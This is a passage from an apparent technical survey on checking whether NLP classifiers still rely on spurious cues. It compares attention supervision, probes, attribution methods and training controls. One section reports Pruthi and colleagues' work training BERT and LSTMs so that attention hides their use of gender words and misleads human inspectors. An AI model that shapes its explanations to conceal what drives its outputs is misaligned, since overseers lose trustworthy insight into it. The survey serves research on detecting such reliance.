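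If the developer deletes v just before a linear classification head, the head can't use v at all. If the developer deletes v in an early layer instead, later layers can compute the cue again from whatever else depends on it. A biography contains pronouns, first names and other hints of gender, so a network that has lost one of these can still use the rest.

The profession experiments are a demanding test of this, because gender still predicted every label during retraining. Even so, the match between predictions and gender fell from 54.0% to 52.0% on Pythia, and rose only from 51.6% to 52.4% on the smaller Gemma model. Removing dozens of units, chosen by people who had inspected each one, evidently left little gender information for a linear classifier to use. Retraining the whole network would give it far more opportunity to recover gender, but neither experiment tried that. A probe that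 found no trace of gender would not prove that it had been removed, because probes are an unreliable test of removal.

Even after one spurious feature is completely removed, the classifier can still learn another. In the August 2026 study of feature strength, probes relied on whichever feature shifted the average activation more, so deleting the strongest cue would make them rely on the next strongest. No substitute appeared in the profession data, which may be because people had removed every unit they considered irrelevant, not just those for gender.

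## Testing whether the classifier has stopped using the cue

A classifier can have a low prior loss and still use a cue, because training may have changed only the quantity that the loss measures. For example, when Herrewijnen and colleagues supervised BERT's attention, the attention moved much closer to the human highlights, but SHAP scores hardly changed.

### Guided and unguided attributions

In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) checked whether training the guided attribution also changes attributions that the loss doesn't act on. They fine-tuned BigBird on SST film reviews, using the same approach as *ER-Test*, and repeated each experiment with 15 random seeds.

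They guided one of three attributions. The first was the classification token's attention in the last layer. The second was attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate how much of each input token reaches the classification token. The third was the input gradient multiplied by the input.

They then computed two more attributions as checks. ALTI uses the vectors that attention mixes as well as the attention weights. DecompX splits each hidden activation into contributions from the input tokens and tracks those contributions through every part of the network, here including the classification head.

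The table shows how well each attribution agreed with the human highlights on SST validation data. The score is the percentage of pairs of highlighted and unhighlighted tokens in which the highlighted one ranked higher, so 50 is chance.

| Guided attribution | Last-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient times input | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
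| Last-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 |
| Rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 |
| Gradient times input | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Guiding attention more than doubled its agreement with the highlights but did not change DecompX's agreement with them. The pattern was similar on 50 Yelp reviews, where attention's agreement rose from 51.9 to 69.7 and DecompX's went from 59.5 to 59.1.

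ALTI rose by 5.5 points, which is too much to be chance over 15 runs. But ALTI uses the last layer's attention, so some increase is likely even if nothing else in the network changes. An unguided attribution is a better check when it has less in common with the guided one.

Guiding attention also raised F1 slightly on every out-of-domain test, from 91.0 to 93.1 on long film reviews and by 0.2 to 0.7 points on the other three sources. Ferreira and colleagues attribute much of this to fewer runs going badly. The DecompX results do not support the explanation in earlier studies, which took better attention together with better out-of-domain accuracy as a sign that the classifier relied more on the highlighted words.

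### Why last-layer attention is easy to satisfy

Suppose a two-layer network classifies "tedious movie", and an annotator has highlighted "tedious". In the first layer, "tedious" attends only to "movie", and the classification token attends only to itself. In the second layer, the classification token attends only to "tedious". Its last-layer attention is then 1 for "tedious" and 0 for "movie", which matches the highlight even though information about "movie" has reached the classification token through "tedious".

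Rollout follows the path through both layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, so rollout treats a token's new vector as half its old vector and half what it attended to. After the first layer, the vector for "tedious" counts as half "tedious" and half "movie". The classification token then takes half of its new vector from that one, which gives each word a rollout of 0.25. To lower the value for "movie", training has to change the first layer as well.

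Ferreira and colleagues measured agreement layer by layer and found this difference. Guiding last-layer attention improved agreement only in the last layer. They also trained a network on the attention loss alone, without class labels, and its attention agreed with the highlights 89.0% of the time although it had never learned to classify reviews.

Guiding rollout or gradient times input had little effect even on the guided attribution. The rollout loss on validation data was 0.064, twice the 0.032 reached by training on this loss alone. Ferreira and colleagues had chosen λ from 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 by classification loss, and Ross and colleagues had warned that choosing this way favours a weak prior. Much larger values of λ lowered the rollout loss but raised the classification loss.

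### Forcing the prior loss down

To find out what happens when the classifier has to satisfy the prior, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a constraint:

minimise the classification loss, subject to prior loss ≤ b

They set b close to the lowest value that training on the prior loss alone could reach. In this kind of training, λ rises while the prior loss is above b and falls while it is below b.

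The next table compares the results. The first two columns of figures show agreement with the highlights and the others show F1.

| Training | Guided attribution | DecompX | SST | Long film reviews | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prior loss | – | 58.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Attention, weighted sum | 78.6 | 58.4 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Attention, constrained | 87.6 | 57.6 | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
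| Rollout, constrained | 89.1 | 76.9 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
| Gradient times input, constrained | 81.5 | 61.3 | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

Constraining attention still left the DecompX score unchanged. Constraining rollout raised it by 18 points, so this classifier probably relied more on the highlighted tokens, but its F1 fell by about three points in-domain and by 1.5 to 2.5 points on the other sources. Constraining gradient times input was unstable, and only about one seed in three reached a low value for both losses.

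Ferreira and colleagues conclude that greater reliance on highlighted tokens does not seem to cause the out-of-domain gains. Across individual runs, agreement with the highlights also did not predict F1 on new sources.

The constraint is extreme, however, because its target for rollout divides all the attribution equally among the highlighted tokens. It therefore also penalises a classifier for making proper use of an unhighlighted word. A looser bound might improve results in the cases where this one makes them worse. The experiment shows that a classifier can agree more closely with the highlights without becoming more accurate, but it doesn't measure reliance on any particular spurious feature, because none of its test sets isolates a known cue. It also covers only one task and one pretrained model.

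### Attention trained to mislead

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, had already trained classifiers to hide their use of chosen words. They added this penalty to the classification loss:

prior loss = −log(1 − total attention on the chosen words)

The penalty is 0.69 if those words get half the attention and 0.01 if they get 1%.

One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians using short biographies. The researchers removed nine tenths of the female surgeons and male physicians, so that gender helped predict the profession. BERT's accuracy was 97.2% with gender words and 95.0% without them. With the penalty at λ = 0.1, average attention on gender words fell from 13.9% to 0.01%, while accuracy stayed at 97.2%.

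In another task, they added an unrelated Wikipedia sentence to each film review and penalised BERT for attending to any of the review's words. Attention on the review fell from 59.0% to less than 0.01%, yet BERT still classified 90.9% of the reviews correctly. Its accuracy was 50.4% when the review was deleted, so it must have been using the review's words despite giving them almost no attention.

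Simpler networks showed how this can happen. In an LSTM, the vectors for neighbouring words also contained the gender information from the pronouns. When the researchers set the LSTM's attention on gender pronouns to zero after training, it still identified the gender of more than 99% of people. A network without connections between words fell to about 50% in the same test. It had learned longer vectors for the pronouns, which made up for their low attention weights. A weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 100 contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 2.

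Three people then looked at the words that the LSTM classifiers attended to most when distinguishing surgeons from physicians. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary classifier's predictions and none of the manipulated classifier's, although both classifiers relied on gender.

This penalty closely resembles the attention losses that developers use in good faith. Pruthi and colleagues considered the versions whose accuracy had barely fallen and chose the one with the least attention on the forbidden words. A developer who wants low attention on "movie" and high validation accuracy would make the same choice, and could accidentally end up with the same kind of classifier.

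### What a probe can show

Instead of using attributions, a developer might train a probe to detect the cue in the hidden activations. Kumar, Tan and Sharma argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that the result can wrongly suggest either that the classifier still uses the cue or that it has stopped, because a probe for the cue may respond to features of the task.

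Suppose the cue is negation and the task is to detect contradictions. One number in the activation records negation, and its sign is always right. A second number records contradiction. In borderline texts, both numbers are 1 or both are −1. In clear-cut texts, the negation number is 3 or −3, and the contradiction number is 1 or −1 with the opposite sign.

A probe that uses only the negation number makes no errors, and the nearest texts are a distance of 1 from its boundary. A probe that gives both numbers a weight of 0.71 also makes no errors, but its nearest texts are a distance of 1.41 from its boundary. Training that maximises this distance therefore produces the second probe, although the contradiction number doesn't improve its accuracy. Under mild conditions, long training with the usual cross-entropy loss leads to the same solution.

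A probe may detect the cue in a network that has discarded it. If negation and contradiction agree in 80% of texts, a probe can predict negation with 80% accuracy from a perfect representation of contradiction alone. A network that still encodes negation directly could produce the same accuracy.

Kumar and colleagues tested using such probes to remove a cue. They first trained classifiers on texts in which the cue never varied, so the classifiers could not have learned to use it. They then repeatedly trained a probe for the cue and deleted the probe's direction from the activations. This should have changed nothing, but on MultiNLI the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever the data used for the removal linked the cue to the label.

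Stopping the removal early did not solve the problem. On artificial data where the cue was text length, the researchers stopped when accuracy began to drop. By then, changing the length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal began.

They recommend running any removal method on a clean classifier first, to see whether it does harm. They also propose a score based on behaviour:

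spuriousness score = |1 − accuracy of the classifier / accuracy of a clean classifier|

Both accuracies are measured on texts in which the cue points to the wrong label. If the classifier being tested gets 60% of these texts right and a clean classifier gets 80%, the score is 0.25. The clean classifier's accuracy shows how hard these texts are when the cue plays no part.

### When behaviour changes but explanations do not

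Training may have worked even if the classifier fails an internal check. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) tested methods that use a second, weaker model to capture a cue and then discourage BERT from relying on it. The cue was that every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, which suggests entailment.

The most successful method raised accuracy on HANS pairs where this cue is misleading from 38.9% to 75.3%, averaged over five seeds. Yet the cue became easier to detect with a probe. The researchers measured this by how much the probe helped to compress a list of which texts contain the cue. The compression factor was 1.9 before fine-tuning, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.8 after this method. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) reports the same tendency for every method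 it compared except its own, so the increase is not inevitable.

A classifier may need to recognise a cue to discount it, so the probe may find information about the cue even if the classifier doesn't rely on it. Accuracy on misleading pairs depends on how the classifier uses that information, so it is better evidence about reliance if the two results conflict.

Attributions can also miss a classifier's reliance on a cue. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted special tokens that determined the label in part of the training data. They confirmed that the classifiers used these tokens by testing them on texts whose labels only the tokens could predict. BERT scored at least 99.7% on these tests, compared with 50% for a BERT that had never seen the tokens in training. They then checked whether each attribution method ranked the planted tokens highest.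 Some of the most popular versions of these methods did poorly even on simple cues, while a method that others had considered too simplistic worked very well for BERT.

The methods can also give contradictory results. In one film review, gradient size gave the name "Eastwood" the highest attribution of any word, LIME gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients gave it a middling one. A developer who used only one of these methods could reach a different conclusion about the name depending on which one they chose.

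Some cues, such as a paragraph's position, don't belong to a word, so token attributions cannot show them. In a question-answering experiment, *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (2021) found that changing the order of paragraphs often changed the answer, which suggests that the model favoured certain positions. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found the opposite error in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, where attributions sometimes indicated reliance on a spurious signal that the model did not use.

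The way Ferreira and colleagues summarise attributions could also hide a real improvement. Suppose a sentence has 11 highlighted tokens and 14 others, one of which is a cue. If the cue falls from the highest rank to the lowest, 11 of the 154 pairs change, so agreement rises by only 7 points. If one sentence in ten contains the cue, the average rises by 0.7 points. The flat DecompX score therefore rules out a broad shift towards the highlighted words, but not the loss of a single cue. To test for that loss, a developer should look at the cue's own attribution.

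*UNMASK* edits the cue out of the text, which avoids having to choose an attribution method. But when a text contained several suspected cues, the language model's edits were meant to remove them together, so some of the change credited to one cue may have come from another.

### Tracking attributions during training

All of these checks apply to a finished classifier. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (Dhayalkar, 2026) proposes tracking attributions during fine-tuning to see when the evidence a classifier relies on stops changing and whether the classifier is starting to rely on a shortcut.

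After each epoch, or pass through the training data, the method computes gradient times input for the same 500 validation texts. It then compares how the tokens rank in successive epochs:

drift = 1 − average rank correlation with the previous epoch

A drift of zero means the ranking has not changed. The "reasoning stabilization point" is the first epoch whose drift, averaged with the next epoch's, is no higher than the median drift for the whole run.

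Dhayalkar fine-tuned two small models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, for five epochs on SST and on a question-answering dataset, with three seeds. In a second experiment, 80% of the training texts began with a planted token that revealed the label. The stabilization point was epoch 3 in every run of both experiments. The share of attribution on the planted token peaked around the same time, while accuracy on validation texts without the token stayed fairly high. Dhayalkar presents this as evidence that attributions can reveal shortcuts that don't show up in accuracy.

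The agreement on epoch 3 is much less informative than it looks, because any steadily falling drift values over five epochs would give the same result. Five epochs give four drift values. Suppose they are 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The median is the average of the middle two, 0.25. The first and second values average 0.4, which is too high, but the second and third average exactly 0.25, so the stabilization point is epoch 3.

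The stabilization point was also the same with and without the planted token, so it can't be used to tell whether a classifier has learned a shortcut. A classifier that relied entirely on the token from the start would have very stable attributions. The share of attribution on the token is more useful, but computing it requires already knowing the cue. The planted tokens did lower the best validation score, by 1.3 to 4.4 points. A test with the tokens flipped would have measured reliance on them directly, but the paper does not include one.

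### Controls for a convincing study

Five controls together rule out the main alternative explanations for an apparent success.

| Control | Alternative explanation it addresses |
|---|---|
| Training on random token labels | Any additional loss would have helped, for example by reducing overfitting |
| Flipped-cue test | Accuracy improved for reasons unrelated to the cue |
| Unguided attributions | Only the measurement in the loss changed |
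| Several seeds | The difference is due to a few lucky or unlucky runs |
| Accuracy on texts without the cue | The classifier relies less on the cue because it has become worse at the whole task |

Random labels should mark as many tokens per text as the human labels do, and training on them should use the same loss and the same search for λ. In Herrewijnen and colleagues' experiments, random tokens often helped almost as much as human highlights.

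The flipped-cue test is the most direct of the five. It needs a clean classifier for comparison, as in Kumar and colleagues' score. If the developer uses flipped texts to choose λ, the final test should use different ones. Unguided attributions then help explain the result. They are most informative when the researchers have first planted a cue and confirmed that the attribution method can detect reliance on it in that kind of network.

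The number of seeds needed depends on how much results vary between runs. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment on long film reviews, guiding attention raised average F1 by 2.1 points. The standard deviation was 4.4 points without guidance and 2.4 with it. Over 15 runs, the standard error of the difference is 1.3 points, so the gain could still be chance. With three runs, the standard error would be 2.9 points. More seeds also show whether a method makes training more dependable, which is not guaranteed. Kamp and colleagues found that attention supervision did not make runs with different seeds agree more often on individual texts.

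The accuracy check matters because a classifier that guesses at random is unaffected by any cue. Replacing identity terms with a single token, for instance, closed both gaps that Liu and Avci measured but made the classifier worse on ordinary comments.

Herrewijnen and colleagues used all five controls, but with only three runs per setting. Ferreira and colleagues ran 15 seeds and checked several unguided attributions, but used neither random labels nor a planted cue.
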